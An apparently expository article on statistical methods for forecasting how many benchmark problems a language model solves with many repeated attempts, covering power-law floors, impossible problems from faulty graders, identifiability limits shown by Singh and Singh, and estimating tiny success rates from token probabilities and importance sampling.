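Suppose 60% of problems are unsolved after 10 attempts and 40% after 100. If the unsolved share follows a pure power law, it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in attempts, so the exponent is log₁₀(1.5), or 0.176. A power law with a floor of 35% also fits both points, but the share above the floor falls from 25% to 5%, so the exponent is log₁₀(5), or 0.70. A floor of 20% also fits, with an exponent of 0.30.

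| Attempts | Unsolved, no floor | Unsolved, floor of 20% | Unsolved, floor of 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 30% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 25% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% | 21% | 35% |
| Attempts for 90% coverage | about 262,000 | never | never |

Points between 10 and 100 attempts would not help much, since the first and last curves differ there by less than 3 percentage points.

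The two curves differ below 10 attempts. The 35% curve fails at a single attempt, where it would put the unsolved share above 100%. Power laws describe only large k, so a fair comparison needs full distributions of success rates. A plain Beta(0.18, 0.98) distribution passes through the two points. So does a point-mass model in which 35% of problems have a success rate of zero and the rest follow Beta(0.81, 4.6). The average success rate on a single attempt is about 16% under the plain Beta and about 10% under the point-mass model. A large benchmark would show that difference, but it comes from the easy problems, and adding a few easy problems to the point-mass model would remove it.

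Further attempts at the unsolved problems are a better test. In a set of 100 problems, 40 have no success after 100 attempts. If the evaluator takes those 40 to 1,000 attempts each, the pure power law predicts about 13 new solutions and the 35% floor predicts 4, a difference large enough that random variation would rarely obscure it. The 20% floor predicts 10, which is hard to tell from 13, but its forecast for a million attempts is still 13 percentage points lower than the pure power law's.

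### How slowly failures point to impossibility

The point-mass model also gives the probability that a particular zero-count problem is impossible. Let R_B(n) = B(a, b + n)/B(a, b), the share of the possible problems that have no success in n attempts. Impossible problems make up a share π of the whole set, and all of them have zero counts. Possible problems with zero counts make up a share (1 − π) R_B(n). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a zero-count problem is impossible is

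π / (π + (1 − π) R_B(n))

In the example with the 35% floor, this is 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%, after 100 failures. Under the pure power law, which fits the same two points, it is zero. Tang and colleagues use the same formula for an empty plot, replacing R_B(n) with the probability that a plant is missing by chance.

More failures raise the probability that a problem is impossible, because fewer possible problems go that many attempts without a success. The odds that the problem is impossible are π/(1 − π) divided by R_B(n), and R_B(n) falls like n^(−a), so the odds grow only like n^a. The table starts with a problem that the model has failed 100 times and that has an even chance of being impossible. Its figures assume that π and a are known and that 100 is well above b.

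| a | Probability impossible after 1,000 failures | After 10,000 failures | Failures needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99% | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 91% | 36,000 |
| 0.3 | 67% | 80% | 1.8 million |
| 0.1 | 56% | 61% | about 600 trillion |

When the exponent a is small, many problems that the model can solve would still show no success in thousands of attempts, so that many failures are only weak evidence that a problem is impossible. Researchers have mostly measured exponents between about 0.2 and 0.5 on language models. In that range, an evaluator who starts from even odds can't run enough attempts on any ordinary budget to become confident that a problem is impossible.

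### Why the counts barely separate π from a

In practice, π and a are unknown as well, and the evaluator has to estimate both from the same counts. A zero-count problem contributes π + (1 − π) R_B(n) to the likelihood, and a larger π with a smaller R_B(n) can give the same total. The positive counts separate the two, because impossible problems never produce them. When the estimate of π is above zero, maximum likelihood in effect fits a and b to the positive counts, computes how many zeros that Beta distribution should produce, and assigns the excess to π.

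The weak step is predicting how many zeros the Beta distribution produces. For n well above b, it produces about 1/a zeros for every problem with exactly one success. The earlier set of 100 problems had 33 zeros and 10 problems with one success. If a is 0.3, the Beta distribution accounts for all 33 zeros and π is 0. If a is 0.5, it accounts for only 20, and the other 13 problems are impossible. At 10,000 attempts, the unsolved share is 8.5% if a is 0.3 and about 15% if a is 0.5. At a million attempts, the shares are 2% and 13%.

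To choose between them, the evaluator can compare the number of problems with two successes to the number with one. The ratio is about (1 + a)/2, so for every 10 problems with one success there should be 6.5 with two if a is 0.3, and 7.5 if a is 0.5. In a set of 100 problems, chance alone moves the number with two successes by 2 or 3. With only these two counts, the evaluator would need several thousand problems to tell the cases apart. Problems with more successes also help, but they are easier, and using them means assuming that one Beta curve describes both them and the hardest problems.

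A Beta distribution with a very small a is almost a point mass at zero. Under Beta(0.01, 1), 87% of problems have p below one in a million. Setting p to exactly 0 for those problems would make no practical difference to a forecast at 10,000 attempts.

Success counts are more helpful when the solvable problems are all fairly easy. Kazdan and colleagues simulated 100 problems, half with a success probability of 0.3 per attempt and half impossible, so true coverage at 1,000 attempts was almost exactly 50%. When every problem got the same number of attempts, their beta-binomial forecast was too high, because the impossible problems had too few attempts to be distinguished from hard ones. Concentrating attempts on the problems with no successes quickly brought the forecast closer to the true coverage.

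A point mass at zero would also help in this simulation. After 20 attempts, a problem with p = 0.3 averages about six successes and has less than one chance in 1,000 of having none. Nearly every problem with no successes therefore belongs to a separate group, and one smooth Beta curve fits the two groups badly. Verine and colleagues found a separate share of impossible problems informative in a similar setting. Kazdan and colleagues also plotted forecasts from a model with a point mass at zero on programming, mathematics and jailbreak data, but kept the plain beta-binomial as their main method.

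Even when problems clearly cluster near a success rate of zero, their rates may not be exactly zero. A hundred attempts aren't enough to distinguish a p of 1 in 100,000 from zero, but a million attempts would solve nearly every such problem. A fitted π is best read as the share of problems whose p is too small to detect with the attempts made so far. Concluding that the model can never solve them requires a reason from outside the success counts.

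### What can make a problem impossible

Truncated sampling is one reason a model may never solve a problem. Many evaluations use top-p sampling, which at each step keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a set threshold and discards the rest. If every correct answer needs a discarded word at some step, the model's success rate on that problem is exactly zero.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem on four benchmarks. They used top-p sampling, with a share of 95%, only on CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems. On that benchmark, Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct had no success on 87 of 140 problems, and all eight Pythia models failed on every problem. Each Pythia model failed 1.4 million times, so by the rule of three its average p on these problems was at most about 2 in a million.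 Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Truncation may have turned some tiny probabilities into exact zeros, but CodeContests is also a hard benchmark, and the results don't separate the effect of truncation from that of difficulty.

Limits on output length can also make p zero. The team allowed 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a formal proof, 512 for an answer to a mathematics question and 1,024 for a program. If the shortest acceptable proof takes 300 tokens, p is zero under the 200-token limit, no matter how capable the model is.

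When the grader checks only a short final answer, a length limit usually lowers p without making it zero. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* prints three of one model's attempts to find the least odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. One reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave a wrong answer after 3,032, and the third was still testing primes when it hit the limit of 4,096. A limit of 1,000 tokens would have turned the success into a failure, but a model could still state 97 within a few words, by a shortcut or a guess, so p would have stayed above zero.

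The remaining cause is an error in the benchmark. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B Instruct solved all but one of 128 grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark within 10,000 attempts. The exception had a wrong reference answer. The problem is to find a man's average loss over three horse races, which is $3.50, but the answer key lists $3 because of a multiplication error.

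The one faulty problem determined the left tail. The public data analysed by Singh and Singh contain 127 GSM8K problems, evidently without the faulty one, since the model solved each at least once. The hardest had 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, and all the others had success rates above 20%. Without the faulty problem, the expected unsolved share at 10,000 attempts is about 2 in 100 million. With it, the share is 0.8% and stays there with more attempts.

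Some models can still be marked correct on a problem with a wrong answer key. The smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct sometimes gave the key's answer of $3, in fewer than a tenth of its attempts. A weaker model can make the same mistake as the answer key while a stronger one avoids it, so π depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

Faulty tests were more common in programming. Of 122 CodeContests problems that came with known correct solutions in Python, 35 (29%) had tests that rejected at least one of them. Some problems allow several correct outputs but the tests accept only one, and some automatically generated test inputs break the problem's rules. A model can still pass by happening to produce the expected output, so most of these faults probably reduce p without making it zero. Faulty tests also can't explain most of the unsolved problems. Even if 29% of all 140 problems were impossible,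 that would be about 40, fewer than half of the 87 that Llama 3 70B Instruct never solved.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, Brown and colleagues found 34 problems whose tests gave inconsistent results on the same code. For 30 of them, the benchmark's own solution sometimes failed. The team ran these tests 11 times and used the majority result. Leaving out the 34 problems produced a similar coverage curve for up to 250 attempts. The faulty tests could affect a forecast for a million attempts much more, because few other problems would remain unsolved by then.

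*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, before and after its maintainers repaired it. Two of the changed tasks had a pass rate of 0% across all the agents tested. After the changes, the rate rose to 23.3% for one, which involves installing Windows 3.11, and to 6.7% for the other, and no task remained unsolved. Two programming tasks rose from 5% to 80% and 67%, so faults in the old version had been lowering p even where some attempts succeeded. An evaluator who had fitted a ceiling to results from the old version might have mistaken a property of the benchmark for a limit of the agents.

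### Why exact zeros may be rare

Wu and colleagues point out that, when sampling without truncation, p is above zero for any problem where the grader accepts some answer of permitted length. Brown and colleagues note that unlimited samples would then give perfect coverage. But this matters little in practice when p is tiny. If a model could solve a problem only with one particular program of 1,000 tokens, and gave each correct token a 90% chance, p would be about 10^(−46), which no forecast that anyone could check would distinguish from zero.

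A stronger argument is that lucky guesses can keep p, the chance of success on one attempt, well above zero. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly at random among them would have a p of 0.001 on every problem and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of failing 10,000 times in a row. Real models don't guess uniformly, and one that strongly favors a wrong answer may almost never give the right one.

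Guessing may contribute to some of the large gains from repeated attempts. Pythia-160M, a small model, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts, but the grader checked only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning in 105 answers by a stronger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, that the GSM8K grader had accepted, and judged it sound in 96 of them. After excluding one problem with a wrong answer key, the reasoning was sound in 11 of the 12 answers to problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time. Most of these rare successes were therefore real, though the sample is small and the problems are easy by current standards.

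Lax graders also set a minimum for p, because they accept some wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers code that passes its unit tests but contains subtle bugs, and finds that when such false positives are penalized, repeated sampling soon brings diminishing and even negative returns. The Terminal-Bench repairs uncovered a similar fault in one task, where a broken set-up had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against. The grader therefore accepted bad outputs, and the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

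Even a small rate of false acceptance removes the ceiling on measured coverage. If the grader wrongly accepts a fraction f of failed attempts, an impossible problem has a measured p of f, and the constant π in the formula becomes π(1 − f)^k. Suppose f is 1 in 10,000 in the example with the 35% floor. The unsolved share after 100 attempts barely changes, but measured coverage now reaches 90% after about 13,000 attempts, compared with the 262,000 that the pure power law predicts, even though the model has solved none of the impossible problems.

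A forecast of the benchmark score should therefore allow for the grader's mistakes in both directions, while a forecast of what the model can do should try to remove them. Reading the zero-count problems helps with both. Tang and colleagues could only weakly distinguish the two kinds of absence from their data. They recommend a strong prior on the share of unsuitable plots, since an ecologist may know how favourable a place is for a species. An evaluator can get similar knowledge by running known correct solutions through the grader, checking the answer key and looking for responses cut off by the length limit. If 10 of the 40 zero-count problems in the two-curve example had graders that reject every correct answer, π would be at least 10% for the benchmark as it stands. After fixing those graders, the evaluator would need to run new attempts on the 10 problems, because the old failures can't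 be used to estimate the new p.

If an audit finds no cause, π can still be positive, but choosing a positive value is then a judgement. That choice is incautious when forecasting harmful outputs, because it means assuming that some requests are permanently safe based on a finite number of failed attempts.

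## What a fixed number of attempts cannot determine

In September 2026, Singh and Singh proved that if an evaluator draws problems at random and makes n attempts at each, the counts generally leave pass@k undetermined for every k above n, even with an unlimited supply of problems. A bigger benchmark gives more precise figures for the share of problems with no successes, one success, two successes and so on, but it does not enable the evaluator to tell impossible problems from very hard ones.

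### Why the counts stop at n moments

Success counts from n attempts give information about only the first n moments of the success rate p (the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n).

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of c successes in n independent attempts is C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c). This is a polynomial of degree n in p, so its average over the problems depends only on the first n moments of the distribution of p. Conversely, n attempts per problem are enough to estimate all n of these moments. The j-th moment is the average of p^j, the chance that j attempts all succeed. For any j up to n, an evaluator can estimate it by picking j of the n recorded attempts at each problem and finding the fraction of problems where all j succeeded.

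The unsolved share R(k) is the average of (1 − p)^k, which contains p^k. For k = 3,

R(3) = 1 − 3E[p] + 3E[p²] − E[p³]

and two attempts per problem provide everything on the right except E[p³]. To complete the proof, Singh and Singh show that the missing moments can change while the first n stay fixed. They start from a flat density and add a ripple, a Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1. Multiplied by any polynomial of degree n or less, the ripple averages to zero. It therefore leaves all the count shares as they were, but it changes R(k) for every k above n.

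Suppose a model makes three attempts at each of a huge number of problems, and a quarter of the problems have no successes, a quarter have one, a quarter two and a quarter three. The success probability p could be spread evenly between 0 and 1, or it could be 0.211 for half the problems and 0.789 for the other half. Both distributions give exactly 25% for each count. But after 10 attempts, 9.1% of problems remain unsolved under the even spread and 4.7% under the two values. After 100 attempts, the figures are 1% and about 1 in 40 billion.

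Statisticians knew about this limit long before language models. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, trace the problem to F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s tried to infer the spread of ability in a population from short psychological tests. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to assume that p takes a limited number of values or follows a named distribution such as the Beta. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, showed that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4n) in the estimated distribution, however many individuals it covers. They measure error as the average distance the values of p would have to move to turn the estimate into the true distribution. For n = 100 this minimum is 0.0025, which is 25 times the p of 0.0001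 that matters most at k = 10,000. Singh and Singh's contribution is to apply the limit to pass@k and calculate how much it matters on real benchmarks.

### Identical counts with different tails

Singh and Singh's most striking example compares two distributions of p. The first is uniform between 0 and 1, so its unsolved share is 1/(k + 1). The second has only 33 values of p, chosen by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a numerical integration method that replaces an integral with a weighted sum over a few points. Those 33 values are enough to reproduce the first 64 moments of the uniform distribution exactly, so the two distributions give identical counts at n = 64.

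The finite set's smallest value is about 0.0013, so its unsolved share falls exponentially once k is well past 1/0.0013. At k = 1,000 the two forecasts are still close, at 0.100% and 0.092%. At k = 10,000 the finite set's forecast is about 1 in 100 million, while the other is 0.01%.

The tail exponent a is also undetermined. Singh and Singh compare the density 2p, whose exponent is 2, with the same density plus a tiny ripple that changes the exponent to 1. The counts again match exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the exponents of the density and the curve determine each other. Their theorem still holds, but it concerns the curve at very large k. An exponent fitted to n attempts per problem depends on the chosen family of distributions. The ambiguity matters little in this example. With the largest ripple that Singh and Singh's construction allows at n = 64, the unsolved shares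 differ by a factor of more than 100 at a million attempts, but both are below one in a billion.

Some distributions are exceptions to the theorem, and two flips per coin can be enough to determine them fully. Tian and colleagues imagine flipping each of many coins twice and getting two heads, two tails, heads then tails, and tails then heads about equally often. The average p must then be 1/2 and the average p² must be 1/4, so the variance of p is zero and practically all the coins are fair.

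The same happens whenever p takes few enough values. Suppose it takes r values, p₁ to p_r, and consider the polynomial (p − p₁)² × … × (p − p_r)². It has degree 2r, so 2r attempts per problem determine its average. That average is zero and the polynomial is never negative, so p must equal one of those r values for every problem. *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2016) cites a related result in which 2r − 1 attempts suffice, but only if the analyst assumes that p takes at most r values.

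By this rule, 64 attempts would determine the distribution if the problems had at most 32 different success rates. This exception is of little practical use because it requires knowing the exact share of problems with each number of successes. Singh and Singh do not conclude that a real benchmark meets the condition just because a numerical calculation shows that it comes close.

### How far past n the counts still help

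Even when the counts don't determine R(k) exactly, they may still limit it to a narrow range. They give the average of any polynomial in p of degree n or less, and such a polynomial can come close to (1 − p)^k even when k is much larger than n. R(k) then differs from the polynomial's known average by at most the largest gap between the polynomial and (1 − p)^k.

*Approximating monomials using Chebyshev polynomials* (Saibaba, 2021) gives an exact formula for the gap in one simple approximation of powers of a number y between −1 and 1. Setting y² = 1 − p applies the formula to this problem. The gap is then the chance that, in 2k tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails differ by more than 2n.

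The typical difference between heads and tails in 2k tosses is √(2k), so n needs to grow only with the square root of k. Once n is about twice √k, exact count shares determine R(k) to within half a percentage point. A hundred attempts per problem would determine it almost perfectly at k = 1,000 and to within about 16 points at k = 10,000. At k = 100,000, the formula gives no useful bound.

These figures limit the absolute error. An error of half a percentage point makes a forecast of the unsolved share useless when that share is only 0.2%. The figures are also calculated for an unlimited number of problems. With a finite number, the count shares have sampling error, and recovering R(k) means adding and subtracting large multiples of those shares, which magnifies the error. Vinayak and colleagues note that only about the first log m moments can be estimated reliably from m individuals, which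 here are problems. For 100 problems, the natural logarithm is less than 5.

Ecologists face a similar limit when they predict how many new species a larger survey would find. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, proved that a sample of n specimens supports reliable predictions only for populations up to about log n times larger than the sample. To predict further, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) adds a power-law assumption. It estimates the exponent as the share of observed species seen exactly once, so it relies on rare species much as the beta-binomial model relies on problems with very few successes.

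### Intervals from the 10,000-attempt data

Singh and Singh measured the ambiguity on *Monkey Business*, a public dataset from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues with 10,000 attempts per problem by several older models. They used four model-benchmark pairs, all with Meta's Llama 3 models.

For each problem, they took the observed success rate in 10,000 attempts as its true p. They then calculated the exact share of problems that would have each number of successes in 16 or 64 attempts, given an unlimited number of such problems. Among all distributions of p that reproduce those shares exactly, they found the lowest and highest R(1,000). These two values bound the identified interval, whose width comes only from the missing moments because there is no sampling error.

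| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 16 attempts | Unsolved after 1,000 | Interval for 1,000, from n = 16 | Interval for 1,000, from n = 64 | Relative width at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 33.1% | 6.73% | 0.092% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% | 3.0% |
| MATH, 70B | 19.3% | 3.14% | 0.0029% to 7.55% | 3.08% to 3.19% | 3.6% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.795% | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% | about 10^(−44)% |
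| CodeContests, 70B | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% | about 3 × 10^(−10)% |

With 16 attempts, the ends of the interval for the 70B model on MATH differ by a factor of about 2,600. At the top end, about 7.5% of the problems are impossible, and 1,000 attempts solve nearly all the others. At the bottom end, the hardest problems have a p of about 0.008, and 1,000 attempts solve those too. A problem with a p of 0.008 has an 88% chance of failing all 16 attempts, compared with 100% for an impossible one, and slightly different numbers of easier problems can offset that gap in the counts. With 64 attempts, the chance of failing them all drops to 60%, and the larger gap is much harder to offset.

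GSM8K is nearly exact at n = 64 for a different reason. The 70B model finds 126 of the 127 problems easy, so the one hard problem, with a p of 0.0013, accounts for all the unsolved share at k = 1,000:

0.9987^1000 / 127 = 0.272 / 127 = 0.00214

With 64 attempts, practically every problem with zero, one or two successes comes from the hard group. If every problem in that group has a p of 0.0013, then 92% have no successes, 7.7% have one and 0.3% have two. If instead half the group were impossible and the other half had a p of 0.0026, the group's average would stay the same but the share with two successes would nearly double, so exact counts rule out this split. The difference matters for the forecast because about 54% of the group would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts under the split, instead of 27%.

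A real evaluator couldn't tell the two cases apart. Only about 1 in 40,000 problems would be from the hard group and have exactly two successes, so doing so would take several hundred thousand problems. The actual benchmark has one hard problem, and 64 attempts at it would most likely produce no successes. Keeping the 128th problem, which has a wrong answer key, would raise the unsolved share at 1,000 attempts from 0.21% to 0.99%.

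The width of the interval also depends on the easy problems. In a synthetic test, Singh and Singh fixed nine hard problems and varied only the success rates of 119 easy ones, all 0.2 or higher. The true unsolved share at k = 1,000 stayed the same to 40 digits, but the relative width varied by a factor of 28 at n = 16 and by a factor of more than 10^16 at n = 64. The intervals were narrowest when the easy problems had similar success rates, because such a cluster behaves almost like a single value of p and leaves more of the moments to constrain the hard problems.

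### Zeros after 10,000 attempts

Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, the 70B model never solved 2 of the 128 MATH problems. If we take p to be exactly zero for both, they contribute 1.56 percentage points of the 3.14% unsolved at k = 1,000, about half the total.

The unsolved share on CodeContests depends far more on this choice, because 87 of its 140 problems had no observed successes. If p is zero for all 87, they contribute 62.1 percentage points to the unsolved share at every k. The other 53 problems contribute 9.2 points at k = 1,000, for a total of 71.3%.

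Singh and Singh also tried the estimate implied by the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a success and half a failure to each problem's record. A zero count then becomes

0.5 / 10,001 ≈ 0.00005

and the chance that such a problem survives 1,000 attempts is about e^(−0.05), or 0.951. The extra half success raises every other problem's p by nearly the same amount, so the whole unsolved share shrinks by this factor:

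0.713 × 0.951 = 0.678

Adding half an imaginary success per problem therefore raises the predicted share of the benchmark solved by 3.5 percentage points. The gap widens quickly with k. At 100,000 attempts, the 87 problems contribute 62 points to the predicted failure rate if their p is zero, but 0.4 points if it is 0.00005. Averaging over the full Jeffreys posterior, rather than using a single value of p, gives about 19 points.

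Singh and Singh then fitted a beta-binomial model to the count shares at n = 64, using the Jeffreys estimates of p, and forecast the unsolved share at 1,000 attempts. For comparison, they drew each problem's p from its Jeffreys posterior and calculated the resulting range.

| Benchmark and model | Posterior median and 95% interval | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.56% (5.96% to 7.12%) | 8.73% |
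| MATH, 70B | 3.04% (2.68% to 3.37%) | 4.34% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.210% (0.090% to 0.380%) | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

The forecast exceeds the interval's upper end by 4.5% to 29% on three rows. On GSM8K it is too low, and even the interval's lower end is more than 85 times the forecast. The 126 easy problems in GSM8K produce a Beta distribution with almost no probability near zero, and the one hard problem is too small a share of the data to change that.

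How serious the GSM8K error is depends on the forecast's purpose. The forecast coverage is 99.999% and the true figure is about 99.8%, a gap that would barely affect the mean squared error used by Kazdan and colleagues. But an error of that size would be disastrous for anyone who cares about the last fraction of a percent, such as a safety team that counts refusals of harmful requests as "successes" and whose unsolved share is therefore the rate of users who never get a refusal.

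On CodeContests, how good the forecast looks depends on the convention for handling zeros. The forecast of 72.3% is very close to the 71.3% obtained by setting the zeros to p = 0, but it lies outside the Jeffreys interval. The choice of convention can't explain the errors in the two MATH forecasts. By the coin-tossing formula, any two distributions with the same counts at n = 64 agree on R(1,000) to within 0.8 points, and both forecasts miss by more than that. The Beta distribution must therefore fail to match the count shares, and a large enough benchmark would show the mismatch without more attempts per problem.

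### Bounds from the zero counts alone

An evaluator who wants a guarantee without assuming a shape can start from q0, the share of problems with no success. Let X be (1 − p)^n, the chance that a problem fails n times. Its average over the problems is q0. Since (1 − p)^k equals X^(k/n), the unsolved share is

R(k) = E[X^(k/n)]

X lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a power of 1 or more can't increase it, and R(k) is at most q0. The curve X^(k/n) also bends upwards, and for such a curve the average of the function is at least the function of the average, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. R(k) is therefore at least q0^(k/n), which gives

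q0^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ q0

For CodeContests with n = 16 and k = 1,000, the bounds are 0.842^62.5 (0.002%) and 0.842 (84.2%). The interval from the full set of counts was 50.3% to 77.5%, so the positive counts narrow the range considerably.

These bounds work with an ordinary number of problems. The evaluator calculates an exact 95% interval for q0, raises its lower end to the power k/n and keeps its upper end. Singh and Singh simulated 20,000 evaluations for each of the four combinations, and the resulting range contained the true R(1,000) every time. But the range was very wide. For the 8B model on MATH, the median range ran from about 10^(−38) to 41.7%. The upper end guarantees coverage of at least 58.3%, but the lower end is so close to zero that it puts almost no upper limit on coverage.

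Using every count share, not just q0, and allowing for sampling error in all of them together would give a tighter range. Singh and Singh describe such a method but did not carry it out. Putting the observed shares straight into the interval calculation doesn't work, because there may be no distribution of p that matches them. With two attempts per problem, for instance, the expected share of problems with exactly one success can't exceed 50% under any distribution of p, but a small benchmark can easily show 60%. The calculation also needs high numerical precision. At n = 64, ordinary 16-digit arithmetic failed on all four combinations, and Singh and Singh needed 120 digits.

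### Reporting a forecast, and the case for judging it by results

For k up to n, Singh and Singh recommend attempting each problem at least k times and reporting the direct estimate, along with the whole testing set-up. For larger k, they ask for three things:

- the exact quantity being forecast and how the attempts were allocated
- the identified interval, or a confidence region that allows for the limited number of problems
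- any forecast from a model such as the beta-binomial, labelled as conditional on that model and accompanied by its accuracy on held-out attempts

The same separation applies to tail exponents. An evaluator could also forecast only for problems with p above, say, 1/n, and report the rest separately as unknown. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) takes a similar approach to estimating animal populations from repeated trapping. Animals that almost never enter a trap make the total impossible to estimate reliably, so the paper proposes estimating only the number of animals whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold.

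A forecaster might object that this is the wrong test. Engineers check whether a model's predictions come true and rarely prove that it is the only model consistent with the data. The beta-binomial model has predicted well. Singh and Singh accept this point and say that their results neither validate nor refute such forecasts in general.

But held-out tests differ in how much they depend on the model's assumed shape. Kazdan and colleagues forecast up to k = 1,000 from an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem. With 100 attempts at every problem, exact counts would determine the answer, so an accurate forecast mainly shows that the method handles sampling noise well. With 10, even exact counts would allow a wide range of answers, so an accurate forecast is evidence for the Beta shape. Tests by Tironi and colleagues provide similar evidence. From 5 attempts per question, they forecast both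 the chance that all 60 attempts succeed and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. On the largest set of questions, the average error across the two measures was 1.4 points. For the first measure alone, the coin-tossing formula, with p in place of 1 − p, allows an error of up to 32 points even with exact counts.

That evidence covers only benchmarks like the ones tested and values of k that somebody has sampled. Kazdan and colleagues did not test on GSM8K.

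### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem concerns problems drawn at random, with only the pooled counts kept. A fixed benchmark with named problems is formally different because each problem has its own unknown p. Different values of p give different probabilities for the problem's count, so in principle the data determine every p, and hence R(k) at any k. Singh and Singh acknowledge this. The distinction offers little practical help, though, because an evaluator sees only one count per problem. Learning the probabilities behind that count would require repeating the n attempts many times, which means making more attempts.

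The theorem also assumes that attempts are independent and that n is the same for every problem. Kazdan and colleagues' adaptive method doesn't meet the second assumption, because it concentrates attempts on the problems with the fewest successes. Singh and Singh reply that sampling hard problems more often can't by itself determine a forecast at large k, and that evaluators should test the combined effect of the allocation and the assumed shape on the result.

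Varying the number of attempts per problem can remove the ambiguity at a particular k if some randomly chosen problems get k attempts. Suppose an evaluator can run 10,000 attempts in total. Dividing them equally among 100 problems gives each problem 100 attempts, so estimating pass@1,000 requires extrapolation. If the evaluator instead runs 1,000 attempts on each of 10 randomly chosen problems, they can estimate pass@1,000 directly, with no assumption about the left tail, but the sampling error is large. If the true unsolved share is 20%, the standard error from 10 problems is about 13 percentage points.

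## Measuring success rates too small to sample

A pass-or-fail count leaves out most of what happens during an attempt. Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator who can read those probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to give an answer it has never given. With these probabilities or a few other kinds of evidence, the evaluator can replace a zero count with a small positive estimate of p, though each kind of evidence relies on its own assumption.

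### The probability of one known answer

The probability of a complete output is the product of its token probabilities, and the success rate p is the sum of these products over every output the grader would accept. The probability of any one correct answer is therefore a lower bound on p. An evaluator who knows a correct answer can compute its probability with one pass through the model and no sampling.

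The bound is extremely loose for long answers. Suppose a worked solution has 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.3, so the model gives a typical token a probability of about 74%. The log-probabilities add up to −150, so the bound is e^(−150), or about 7 × 10^(−66). But if the model could write e^140 other correct solutions that were about as likely, p would be e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. With e^150 of them, the model would solve the problem every time, and one solution isn't enough to estimate how many others there are.

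In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reject this shortcut partly for that reason. They add that even a single text can require summing several probabilities, because a model can produce the string "123" as one, two or three tokens.

Sometimes a fixed rule describes which outputs count as successes, though not when a unit test or a judge of harmfulness decides. In one such case, *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) estimates the total probability of all the texts that a set of rules converts into a given target. Earlier methods kept only the most likely texts, which gave a lower bound with an unknown error. The new method randomly chooses which partial texts to keep and divides each kept text's probability by its chance of being kept, so the estimate is right on average.

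Token probabilities are more useful when the graded part of the output is short. Suppose the grader reads only a one-token answer at the end of the reasoning. The evaluator can sample the reasoning 100 times and each time record the correct token's probability instead of whether it appeared. The average is an unbiased estimate of p, and it is above zero even if all 100 attempts fail. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, summed token probabilities in a similar way to estimate the chance that a chosen token appears anywhere in 50 tokens of text from GPT-2, a small early model. For the rarest tokens, with chances of a few in a billion, the standard error was under 1%.

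This works well when many lines of reasoning each give the correct token a small probability. If the model gets the answer only through an insight that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, 100 samples will probably miss it, and the average will reflect little more than lucky guesses.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes successes more common and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator samples from a second model, the proposal, that succeeds more often. If P(y) is the original model's probability of an output y and Q(y) is the proposal's, then

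p = average over the proposal's outputs of success(y) × P(y)/Q(y)

where success(y) is 1 or 0. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 and the proposal makes every correct output 1,000 times as likely. A thousand samples then contain about ten successes. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 10 × 0.001/1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (October 2024), Wu and Hilton tested this idea on a different source of randomness. They varied the input at random, while their models, which had only one to four layers, always chose the most likely next token. They estimated how often a random input would produce a chosen token, for tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Each method could run the model 65,536 times, so a plain count would nearly always have been zero. They used about 4 billion runs to get the true values.

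Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods were forms of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it to the rare event, so they didn't need any observed successes. The better of these two split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined the parts from different runs, which turned 65,536 runs into more than 4 billion artificial ones. It assumed the two parts were independent. Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton point out that it must fail when searching cannot find a success.

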